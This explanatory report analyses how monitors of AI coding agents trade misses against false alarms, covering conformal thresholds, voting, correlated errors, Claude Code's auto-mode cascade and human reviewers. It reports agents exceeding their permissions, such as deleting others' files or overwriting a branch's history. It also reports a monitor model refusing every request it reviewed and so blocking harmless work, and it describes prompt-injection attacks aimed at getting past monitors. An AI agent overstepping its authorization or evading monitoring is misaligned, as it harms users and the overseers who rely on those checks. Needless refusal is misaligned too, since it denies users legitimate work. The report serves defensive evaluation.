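Selective risk counts a miss and a false alarm as the same kind of error, so it is a poor target when a wrong response is the main danger. The same 100 cases show this.

| Cases the monitor judges | Coverage | Selective risk | Alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 13% | 24 | 25% |
| All except those with a 25% chance | 80% | 10% | 24 | 25% |
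| Only those with a 3.6% chance | 56% | 3.6% | 0 | None to count |

Withholding verdicts on the 20 cases with a 25% chance of a problem lowers selective risk but removes no false alarms. Withholding verdicts on the next 24 lowers it much further, but only because the monitor no longer raises any alarms. Where real problems are rare, a monitor can reach a very low selective risk by confidently passing harmless cases.

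The developer instead needs to limit the share of false alarms among the alarms the system acts on. Acting does more good than harm overall if that share is below b/(b + h), which is one minus the break-even precision. With b = 10 and h = 20, fewer than a third of those alarms can be false.

Even this limit applies only to alarms as a group. Suppose the system acts on 50 alarms with a 95% chance of being right and 50 with a 45% chance. The average is 70%, above the 67% needed, but acting on any of the weaker alarms would be expected to do more harm than good. The limit works best as a check on thresholds the developer has already set from the probabilities.

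### Setting a limit from held-out cases

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that keeps an error below a set level without trusting the monitor's probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use n labeled cases kept out of training:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and B that can only fall as the threshold becomes stricter. One option is a loss of 1 when the system acts on a harmless case and 0 otherwise, so that B = 1.
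2. For each threshold λ, calculate the average loss R(λ) on the n labeled cases.
3. Use the least strict threshold for which [n/(n + 1)] × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable loss.

The term B/(n + 1) allows for the next case going as badly as possible. To keep wrongful responses to 1% of all cases, a developer with 999 labeled cases would pick the lowest threshold that produced no more than nine wrongful responses among them, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%.

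The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. This expectation is an average over all the labeled samples the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a bad threshold. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the method can set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate with 19 harmless cases, whereas Gao's method, which certifies the individual threshold, needs 59.

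It is harder to guarantee a limit on the share of false alarms among those acted on, because a stricter threshold can raise that share. Suppose the ten strongest alarms include four false ones and the next 14 include two. If all 24 are acted on, 25% are false, but acting on only the ten strongest raises the share to 40%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their method can fail by almost any amount when a stricter threshold can increase the loss.

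Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, addresses the problem by rewriting the condition. Applied to alarms, it uses the loss

1 (if the system acts on a harmless case) − α (if the system acts at all) + α.

The average of this loss is at most α exactly when the share of false alarms among the alarms acted on is at most α. Acting on a real problem lowers the loss by α, and a stricter threshold would remove that reduction.

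An earlier repair replaces each case's loss with the worst loss it would have at any stricter threshold. The repair is useless for this condition because it removes the credit for every correct alarm and keeps the system from ever acting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a milder version that makes the same change to the average loss instead of each case's loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues had proved that the milder version works as the number of labeled cases grows without limit, but left open whether it works with a limited number.

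Angelopoulos's solution depends on stability. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the share of wrong verdicts among the labeled cases is acceptable, then checks how far that threshold moves when one case is left out. If K is the largest such move, counted in places in the ranking, the share of right verdicts among those given is at least

1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1),

where E[K] is the average value of K. With 1,000 labeled cases, α at one third and an average K of 3, the guaranteed share drops only from 66.7% to 66.3%.

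In a test on photographs, Angelopoulos used 1,000 labeled images to set thresholds with a target accuracy of 90%. Resampling those images gave an estimated correction of 0.6 percentage points, though Angelopoulos does not prove that this estimate is valid. Accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. An older procedure, which requires the threshold itself to meet the target with 90% probability, was much more cautious.

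To apply the method to a monitor, a developer could use past alarms as the labeled cases, so that every wrong verdict is a false alarm. Someone would have to check whether each alarm was right. At the earlier example's rate of 123 alarms per 10,000 actions, collecting 1,000 alarms would take about 81,000 actions.

These guarantees all assume that the labeled cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kind of agent or an attacker who learns what the monitor lets through breaks this assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for data that have changed, but it adds up the differences between the new case and every labeled one. With a loss between 0 and 1 and 1,000 labeled cases, a difference of only 0.001 from each makes the bound useless. If the developer knows how the mix of cases has changed, weighting the labeled cases to match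 can restore the guarantee, but otherwise the only safe check is to label new cases.

### Predicting whether a guardrail is right

Some companies cannot label recent cases because their privacy rules forbid staff to read users' inputs. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested a way around this at Microsoft. A second model receives a text and the decision that a guardrail, or guard model, made about it, then predicts whether that decision is right. The second model learns only from public labeled data and needs no access to the guardrail's internals.

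The team tested three guardrails on 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and ordinary text. Each time, they trained the second model on 12 datasets and tested it on the one left out. The guardrails were right in only 58% to 69% of cases, averaged over the datasets. Ranking their decisions by the second model's confidence reduced the AURC from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. At the best settings, the system kept 37.5% to 52% of decisions at an observed error rate of 15%, and 24% to 36% at an error rate of 10%.

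Those results show that the ranking carries over to unfamiliar data, but they do not guarantee the same error rates in use. The team measured the error rates on the test data after pooling the datasets, while a developer has to choose a threshold before seeing any labels. The second model's probabilities would be a poor guide to that choice, because their expected calibration error was at least 0.2. GPT-5.4 was better than the smaller models at spotting wrong decisions, but the interface did not provide the probabilities needed to rank decisions.

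The 15% error rate also combines misses and false alarms. The guardrails missed 46% to 59% of harmful texts but raised false alarms on only 6% to 10% of harmless ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, misses would be about six to eight times as common as false alarms. Most of the second model's gains could therefore come from finding misses, so the 15% does not show how many of the remaining alarms are false. Faulkner and colleagues suggest sending the doubtful decisions to a stronger automated evaluator where privacy rules allow it.

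### Errors at the top of the ranking

Raising a threshold helps only if the most confident verdicts are also the most reliable. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) found that this was not always true of malware detectors. The study tested ten detectors and four variants of an abstention method on Android apps over 30 months, using 16 ways of scoring confidence. The detectors received 400 new labels each month.

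Detectors typically made errors on about 8.1% of apps, but the detector with the best overall F1 score was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1% of verdicts. CADE, which measures how far an app lies from typical examples, was wrong on 16.8% of its most confident 1%. CADE's method assumes that errors occur on unusual apps, but many occurred on apps that looked typical. Its error rate stayed higher than if verdicts had been selected at random until about the most confident 35% were included. The best detector had this problem only at the very top, and its error rate fell to 5.5% across its most confident 10% of verdicts. A developer who reserved the most drastic response for either detector's most confident verdicts would have applied it where errors were unusually common.

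Herzog and colleagues also set a threshold each month that would have withheld an average of 400 verdicts a month over the previous six months. For 9 of the 16 scores, this lowered F1 on the remaining verdicts, because the system withheld correct detections faster than it removed errors. One detector's F1 fell from 39.1% to 25.8% with one confidence score and rose to 43.2% with another, even though the verdicts were identical before any were withheld and the second score was worse at ranking errors. Part of that difference may come from the share of verdicts withheld, which was 10.2% with one score and 16.2% with the other.

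The ranking can also get worse over time. The score that had raised F1 gave a wrong verdict more doubt than a right one 62% of the time in the first six months, but only 48% of the time in the last six, which is no better than guessing. These results are for one type of malware detector, and detection held up much better on three other datasets. Still, they are a reason to count errors among the most confident alarms directly, and to repeat the count as the system changes.

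### Groups that lose from abstention

One objection to abstaining is that it may help most people but harm a few. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, warn that abstaining may reduce errors only for majority groups, and cite earlier work by Jones and colleagues in which some groups became worse off while overall accuracy rose. Suppose a monitor gives 100 verdicts on cases from one group, of which 10 are wrong but high-confidence and 40 are correct but low-confidence. If it withholds those 40, 10 of the remaining 60 verdicts are wrong, so the group's error rate rises from 10% to 17%. If the monitor oversees AI agents, the group might be security researchers, whose legitimate commands can resemble attacks.

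Lenders and colleagues respond by also withholding predictions that appear unfair. Their system searches for combinations of characteristics, such as a particular race and level of education, that go with unfavorable predictions. It then compares each person in such a group with similar people inside and outside a favored group. If the prediction looks unfair but the classifier is confident, the system passes it to a human reviewer with an explanation. If it looks unfair and the classifier is unsure, the system reverses it. This made error rates more similar across groups for the predictions that were not withheld. Automatic reversal would be risky for a safety monitor, though, because it could cancel a correct alarm.

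A limit on the average false-alarm rate does not protect a small group either. If 10% of users have a false-alarm rate of 32% and everyone else has a rate of 2%, the average is only 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control several risks at once by finding the threshold each one needs and using the strictest. A developer could do this for each group of users, though this would cause more misses. Both remedies require knowing who belongs to which group, which may not be possible when monitoring agents.

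### Better verdicts or better abstention

A developer could also train a model to decide for itself when to abstain, but the apparent benefit may come from better answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined this in language models that answer factual questions (*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, 2026). One training method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a simpler approach that leaves the original model unchanged and withholds its least confident answers.

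A fair comparison of how well models abstain requires equal coverage, meaning that each model answers the same share of questions. A model that answers 80% of questions and gets 90% of those right may be at least as good at abstaining as one that answers 5% and gets 99% right, because it might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. At equal coverage, a method can lower the error rate only by answering more questions correctly or by withholding more of the answers that would have been wrong.

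Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. It withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong, which leaves 15 errors in 70 answers, a rate of 21%. If training also corrects a net five of those 70 answers, the rate falls to 14%, even though the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

TruthRL's advantage was of this kind. On average across three models and three sets of questions, 84.3% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. The simpler approach reached 84.6% when its confidence score measured how much repeated answers agreed in meaning, but only 59.5% with a basic score. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more correct answers.

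The team then trained models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterward. At equal coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is modest, and a monitor's task differs from answering factual questions. But a separate threshold is also practical for monitors, because a developer can adjust it without retraining the model when the cost of a review or the harm of a false alarm changes.

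## Asking a second monitor before acting

When one monitor's verdict is too unreliable to act on, a developer can run a second monitor and act on the combined result. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the verdicts and on how often the two monitors are wrong about the same cases.

### Either, both, or two of three

Suppose each monitor has a false-alarm rate f and misses a share m of real problems. Suppose their errors are also independent, so a mistake by one monitor doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another.

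Suppose two monitors make independent errors, each with a false-alarm rate of f and a miss rate of m. If the system acts when either monitor raises an alarm, it leaves a harmless case alone only when neither does. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 1 − (1 − f)², or 2f − f². It misses a real problem only when both monitors miss it, which happens at a rate of m².

If the system acts only when both monitors raise an alarm, the false alarm rate falls from f to f² and the miss rate rises from m to 2m − m².

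With three monitors, the system can act when at least two raise an alarm. A false response then happens if all three raise false alarms (f³) or exactly two do (3f²(1 − f)), for a total probability of 3f² − 2f³. By the same reasoning, the miss rate is 3m² − 2m³.

The table applies these formulas to monitors with a 1% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate. The last two columns assume that one case in a thousand is a real problem. In those columns, b is the good done by a correct response and h is the harm done by a response to a false alarm.

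| The system acts when | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Largest h at which it still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor fires | 1% | 10% | 8% | 0.09b |
| Either of two fires | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0.05b |
| Both of two fire | 0.01% | 19% | 89% | 8b |
| Two of three fire | 0.03% | 2.8% | 77% | 3.3b |

Acting only when at least two of three monitors raise an alarm produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than using a single monitor, but takes three times as much computation. At this base rate, it is the best of the four rules when b is between about 1.2 and 1,090 times h. Above that range, a miss is so harmful that the system should act on any alarm. Below it, the system should act only when both of two monitors raise an alarm.

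Chemical plants and refineries use the same rules for the sensors that trigger an emergency shutdown. Process-safety engineers write them as 1oo2, 2oo2 and 2oo3, for "one out of two" and so on, and call a needless shutdown a spurious trip. A spurious trip stops production, and restarting a plant is hazardous. Engineers tend to choose 1oo2 where a failure to shut down would be the worst outcome, and 2oo2 where spurious trips are the bigger worry. 2oo3 is common where both matter, and it lets technicians take one sensor out for repair while the other two keep working.

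### Errors that monitors share

The results of those formulas depend mostly on the monitors' errors being independent. Suppose two monitors each raise 100 false alarms on the same 10,000 harmless actions. If their errors are independent, both will flag only about one of those actions, so requiring both alarms before responding removes about 99 of the 100 false responses that one monitor alone would cause.

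Now suppose the two monitors fail on the same cases. Both flag the same 100 harmless scripts with alarming names, and both miss the same 100 deletions because neither has access to the folder's contents. There are still 100 false responses and 100 misses, whether the system acts on either alarm or requires both. The second monitor doubles the cost of monitoring without changing the results, and a third of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

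Most pairs of monitors will fall somewhere in between. If each has an error rate e, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about a case is

e² + ρe(1 − e).

| Correlation between errors | False alarms when both must fire | Misses when either may fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between two monitors' false alarms makes joint false alarms eleven times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. With one real problem in a thousand cases, the precision of acting only when both monitors flag a case falls from 89% to 43%. The proportional increase is largest when each monitor's false-alarm rate, f, is low, because the joint rate for independent errors, f², is then so small that even a few shared mistakes exceed it.

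Monitors share errors when they lack the same information. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, for example, examines 143 actions in which a coding agent exceeded its permissions, such as by deleting a colleague's files. In 132 of them, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any output the agent had received. Nine models, judging the actions in ten settings, missed between 29% and 87% of the 143. The setting that best separated permitted actions from forbidden ones still missed 29% of the forbidden ones and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

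When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, misses fell in all ten settings, from 58% to 9% on average, and false alarms fell from 25% to 9%. A vote among those models could not have supplied that rule. So a second monitor with different information may help more than one that only runs on a different model. A developer can check how much a second monitor adds by running both on the same labeled cases and counting the errors they share. Two monitors that each raise false alarms on 1% of 10,000 harmless cases would share about one false alarm if their errors were independent. If they share 30, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms from 100 to 30 instead of to one.

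### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Their readings could have been compared, but an automatic system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) acted on only one. MCAS pushed the nose down when that sensor showed a high angle. According to the FAA (2020), Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some extreme maneuvers outside normal flight.

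KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the first of two crashes. On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew cut off electric power to the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS moves. In their report afterward, the crew mentioned neither the cut-off nor the stall warning that had run throughout the flight.

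A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning. The left stall warning began as the nose wheel lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS worked only with the wing flaps up, and it began to push the nose down soon after the crew retracted them for the second time, almost five minutes into the flight. The captain used the electric trim switch to move the stabilizer back, but each use also reset MCAS, which could push the nose down again five seconds later.

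This happened more than 20 times in six and a half minutes, while the first officer searched the checklists for the cause. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed over control without mentioning how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The crash killed all 189 people on board.

The pilots' manuals and training had not covered MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, and Lion Air had not. Investigators listed reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

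On 10 March 2019, false sensor values set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

MCAS raised a false alarm on both flights, since neither aircraft was near a stall when MCAS first activated. The benefit b of a correct activation was a heavier control column in a rare maneuver. Because the harm h of a wrong one was the loss of the aircraft, almost every activation would have had to be right for MCAS to do more good than harm.

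Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. The limit had to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The 21-degree error on the Lion Air flight was almost four times the limit.

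If the readings are closer than that, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. This dampens the effect of a sensor whose signal wobbles by a few degrees.

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so when they disagree, MCAS has no reading it can rely on. Switching it off is acceptable only because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The comparison would also miss a case where both sensors were wrong by about the same amount. If the electronics detect that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS keeps using the other alone. The FAA considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, a judgment that again depends on the failures being independent.

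The redesign also limits what MCAS can do in those cases. It can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises, moving the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees, and the pilots must still be able to hold the aircraft level using the control column alone.

### A fast filter followed by a slower check

Claude Code's auto mode also requires two verdicts before it blocks an action, but it runs the checks in sequence, which engineers call a cascade. A cascade has the same error rates as a vote in which both monitors must flag the action, but it uses less compute because the second check runs only on cases the first one flags. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

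The agent can skip both checks when it reads files, edits the project folder, or does anything covered by a user's own narrow permissions, such as permission to run a code formatter. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends broad permissions that would let the agent run any code.

Everything else goes to the monitor, a language model that works through a fixed list of questions. It first checks what a command would actually do, so wrapping a deletion in a script should not hide it. It then compares the action with more than twenty rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or destinations, and bypassing review or disrupting other people's work. Next it checks for exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. Last, it checks whether the user authorized the action, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as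 unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, which cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions it reviewed, which raised misses from 6.6% to 17%.

With only 52 cases behind it, the 17% is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

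The two stages have the same blind spots because they read the same user messages and commands, with the same instructions except for the last one. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognized the danger but accepted something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which the monitor took as consent to overwrite the branch's history. A third stage that read the same messages might well make the same mistake. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the monitor's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

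Auto mode also has a probe that uses different information from the monitor. The probe scans web pages, files and command outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. The monitor never receives those texts. An attacker therefore has to get the planted text past the probe and then get the agent to propose a command that looks harmless to the monitor, which the text cannot influence. The probe and the monitor could still both fail, but not because the same sentence misled them both.

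### Why a false block is "survivable"

The agent receives the reason for each block and an instruction not to work around it. If the agent is blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session while running without a user interface, the program ends because there is nobody to ask.

Anthropic says that letting the agent continue after a block makes false positives "survivable". With a 0.4% false positive rate per check, if a single block ended the session, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 independent checks would fail (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Because the agent can continue, these sessions need less than one retry on average.

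If one action in a hundred is dangerous, the second stage is worthwhile only if a correct block does less than about 77 times as much good as a false block does harm. Stopping the deletion of a company's database is surely worth more than 77 retries, so the first stage alone would be better if false blocks caused only retries. But with 8.5% false alarms, a harmless session of 200 checks would have 17 false blocks on average, and about a quarter of such sessions would reach the limit of twenty. At that limit, a false block would interrupt the user or end the run instead of causing a retry.

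The same limits are vulnerable to repeated errors. If false blocks were independent, about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 checks would have three in a row. But an agent with a good reason to use a particular server will probably try it again, and the monitor will probably block it again. If each retry after a false block had a 50% chance of being falsely blocked too, about 18% of harmless sessions would reach three in a row.

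Anthropic's current configuration guide attributes repeated blocks for the same destination to missing context, and advises users to list the servers and code repositories they trust. Users can also review recently blocked actions and tell the agent to retry one. Some rules, such as the one against sending data outside, apply even if the user asks for the action.

### Error rates published since

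Later tests gave very different results, depending mostly on how clearly the user had said what was allowed.

| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ambiguous operations tasks, early test | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Planted dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not given |
| Attacks inserted into real sessions, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
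| Ambiguous operations tasks, November 2026 | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| The same actions with permissions spelled out | 8% of 24 | 2% of 52 |

Researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich ran the early test on 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs or cleaning up branches, many of them deliberately vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the counts. The misses include actions that changed something but never reached the monitor.

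The planted commands come from the Anthropic study that also tested human reviewers. Apollo Research, a safety company, showed Anthropic some of the inserted attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Without a new false-block rate, nobody can tell how much of that gain came from blocking more actions overall.

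Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models through planted instructions succeeded with auto mode on. But only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the monitor to prevent.

The November test, in *Explicit authorization scope*, compared three products on the same 128 tasks, using newer models. OpenAI's Codex missed 93% of forbidden actions and blocked 10% of permitted ones. Qwen Code missed 80% and blocked 31%. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Of the 30 actions that Claude Code's monitor blocked, 11 were forbidden, a precision of 37%, compared with 32% for picking at random. The counts are small and unstable. Three passes over the same 24 forbidden actions gave 13, 10 and 16 misses.

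The researchers also tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as Claude Code's monitor. It refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. As a result, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but false blocks on 224 harmless actions from another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134. A cascade whose second stage fails this way is no better than its first stage, which its designers set to be overcautious.

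Spelling out the permissions helped far more than using the stronger model. Claude Code's monitor had fewer misses and fewer false blocks on the same actions when one added sentence specified, for example, whose files the agent could delete and in which part of the system. When all three products reran the 128 tasks with the added sentence, no agent proposed a forbidden action. Those sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct, unlike many instructions from busy users.

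## Handing doubtful cases to people

Busy users often don't specify what an agent may touch, but they can usually answer if asked. Passing a doubtful case to a person or another model is called deferral. The earlier rule, which called for a review when the probability of a real problem lay between two limits, assumed that the reviewer was always right. Reviewers make mistakes, more often on some kinds of cases than others, so a system has to consider how likely the reviewer is to be wrong on a given kind of case as well as its own uncertainty.

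### Deferring where the person does better

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this approach learning to defer. A model either answers a case itself or passes it to a person, whose decision then stands. For case i, let yᵢ be the correct answer, Mᵢ the model's answer and Dᵢ the person's. Let sᵢ be 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimizes

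Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × ℓ(yᵢ, Mᵢ) + sᵢ × ℓ(yᵢ, Dᵢ)],

where ℓ is the loss from an answer. Ordinary abstention replaces the person's loss, ℓ(yᵢ, Dᵢ), with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never made mistakes.

One example is a model that looks for melanoma and is poor at recognizing the kind without pigment. Ordinary abstention would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing that kind, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

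Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all errors count equally. The quantity to minimize is then the error rate of whoever decides,

L = E[(1 − s) × 1{M ≠ y} + s × 1{D ≠ y}],

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For a case with features x, the best policy is to defer when

P(D = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x).

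The left side is the chance that the person is right, and the right side is the chance that the most likely answer is right. If asking the person counts as a fraction c of an error, the person's chance of being right must be higher than the most likely answer's by at least c.

Suppose a monitor checks 100 network commands and 100 file deletions. It classifies 70% of the network commands and 85% of the deletions correctly. The user knows which files matter but not which servers are risky, and so judges 98% of the deletions correctly but 60% of the network commands.

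| Who decides | Network commands judged correctly | Deletions judged correctly | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor, always | 70 | 85 | 155 |
| The user, when the monitor is less than 80% sure | 60 | 85 | 145 |
| The user, where the user does better | 70 | 98 | 168 |

Deferring whenever the monitor is unsure gives worse results here than never asking the user at all.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total of 1 among the answers, and the loss on each case is

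−log q(y) − 1{D = y} × log q(defer),

where q is the share an answer receives. Every case pushes up the share of the correct answer, and a case that the person got right also pushes up the share of "defer". For the deletions in the example, training would ideally end with 43% on the likelier verdict, 8% on the other and 49% on "defer", so the user decides. For the network commands, "defer" would get 37.5% and the likelier verdict 44%, so the monitor decides.

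A developer could instead train the monitor alone, estimate the user's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can fail when the monitor is too simple to learn everything. Training then fits the monitor to all the cases, including those the user already handles well, when it should concentrate on the ones the user gets wrong.

Their own loss has a weakness with simple models too. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that earlier losses of this kind lack realizable H-consistency, which means that training might not find a model that works with the person without errors, even if one exists among models of the chosen type. The paper develops stronger guarantees and extends them to several experts. In 2026, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* covered the case where the available experts change over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer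 with Expert-Conditional Advice* cited recent work on missing expert decisions and on controlling how much work each expert receives. A company could use such methods to send a doubtful deletion to the owner of the files and a doubtful network command to a security engineer.

To train any such system, a developer needs to know how reviewers decide cases where the right answer is known. Real problems are rare when monitoring AI agents, so the practical way to learn this is to plant problems for reviewers to judge.

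### One planted command among many prompts

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in the same study that measured auto mode's 89% block rate. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

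Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The drop suggests fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who approved everything quickly. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the command, since about 83% did so even early in a session.

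Auto mode also blocked almost all of the few commands that the testers rejected. It let 116 commands through, and the testers rejected only six of those. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Letting the testers overrule auto mode on the 937 commands it blocked would have been far worse, because they approved 800 of them. A reviewer who knows a monitor has flagged a command would presumably check it more carefully than someone clicking through routine prompts, but the study did not test that.

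The testers had no project of their own at risk. They knew they were in a test, though not what it measured, which could have made them more careful or less careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers or the monitor would have stopped.

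In Anthropic's data from real use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could reflect careful review if nearly all the commands are harmless. But 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so frequent prompts may lead people to remove the check altogether. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work, so the approval method may not explain the whole gap.

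### A reviewer who approves nearly everything

Suppose a reviewer stops a share u of the real problems and, by mistake, a share k of the harmless cases. With p, b, h and c as before (the probability of a real problem, the good done by a correct response, the harm done by a wrong one and the cost of a review), a review is worth

pub − (1 − p)kh − c

compared with doing nothing. Acting without a review is worth pb − (1 − p)h. The table uses the earlier values, b = 10, h = 20 and c = 1. The last column returns to the batch of 100 cases in which the system sent 44 to a reviewer, 23 of them real problems.

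| Real problems stopped (u) | Harmless cases stopped (k) | Review is the best choice when p is | Net gain from 44 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.10 to 0.95 | 186 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.20 to 0.90 | 142 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.33 to 0.75 | 50 |
| 14% | 3% | never | −24 |

The last reviewer resembles the testers, with the 3% taken from the share of prompts that users reject. This reviewer stops about 3 of the 23 real problems and lets the other 20 through, as if nothing had been flagged. The benefit of stopping those three does not outweigh the burden of 44 reviews and the occasional harmless case stopped by mistake, so the company would do better with no monitor.

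Acting on the 24 strongest alarms without review would have gained 60. With this reviewer, review is better than doing nothing only when p is above 0.80, and better than acting without review only when p is below 0.66, so it is never the best choice. This would still be true at the testers' early rate of 17%.

A developer who looked only at the number of reviews would miss all of this. The logs would show that a person had approved every doubtful action, and those approvals might make most of the monitor's alarms look false.

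### The daily queue

Careful reviewers can still fail if they get too many alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, all checked by a monitor, and 20 of them are real problems. The monitor catches 18 of the 20, but its false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds about 400 false alarms. At ten minutes each, the 418 alarms would take about 70 hours to review, and one reviewer with six hours a day can handle only 36 of them.

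To keep up, the reviewer needs a monitor whose precision is at least

(real problems caught per day × minutes per review) / (minutes available per day).

Here that is 18 × 10 / 360, or 50%, but the monitor's precision is 4.3%. To reach 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to less than a twentieth of its current value.

A reviewer who picked alarms at random would find about 1.6 real problems a day, and the backlog would grow by 382 alarms. Clearing the queue would leave 52 seconds per alarm, which would make the kind of approval seen in Anthropic's study more likely. The company would do better to raise the threshold. If the monitor then caught only 12 of the 20 problems but raised just 24 false alarms, the reviewer could examine all 36 alarms properly and find up to 12 problems. Reviewing only the original monitor's 36 highest-scoring alarms would have the same effect.

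Even that schedule is too tight, because alarms come in bursts. In the standard model of a single queue, with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait before a review starts is

minutes per review × ρ/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With ten-minute reviews, the wait averages 10 minutes at 50%, 40 minutes at 80% and 90 minutes at 90%, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 100%. To keep the reviewer busy no more than 80% of the time while still catching 18 problems a day, the monitor would need a precision of 63%.

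### False alarms during colonoscopies

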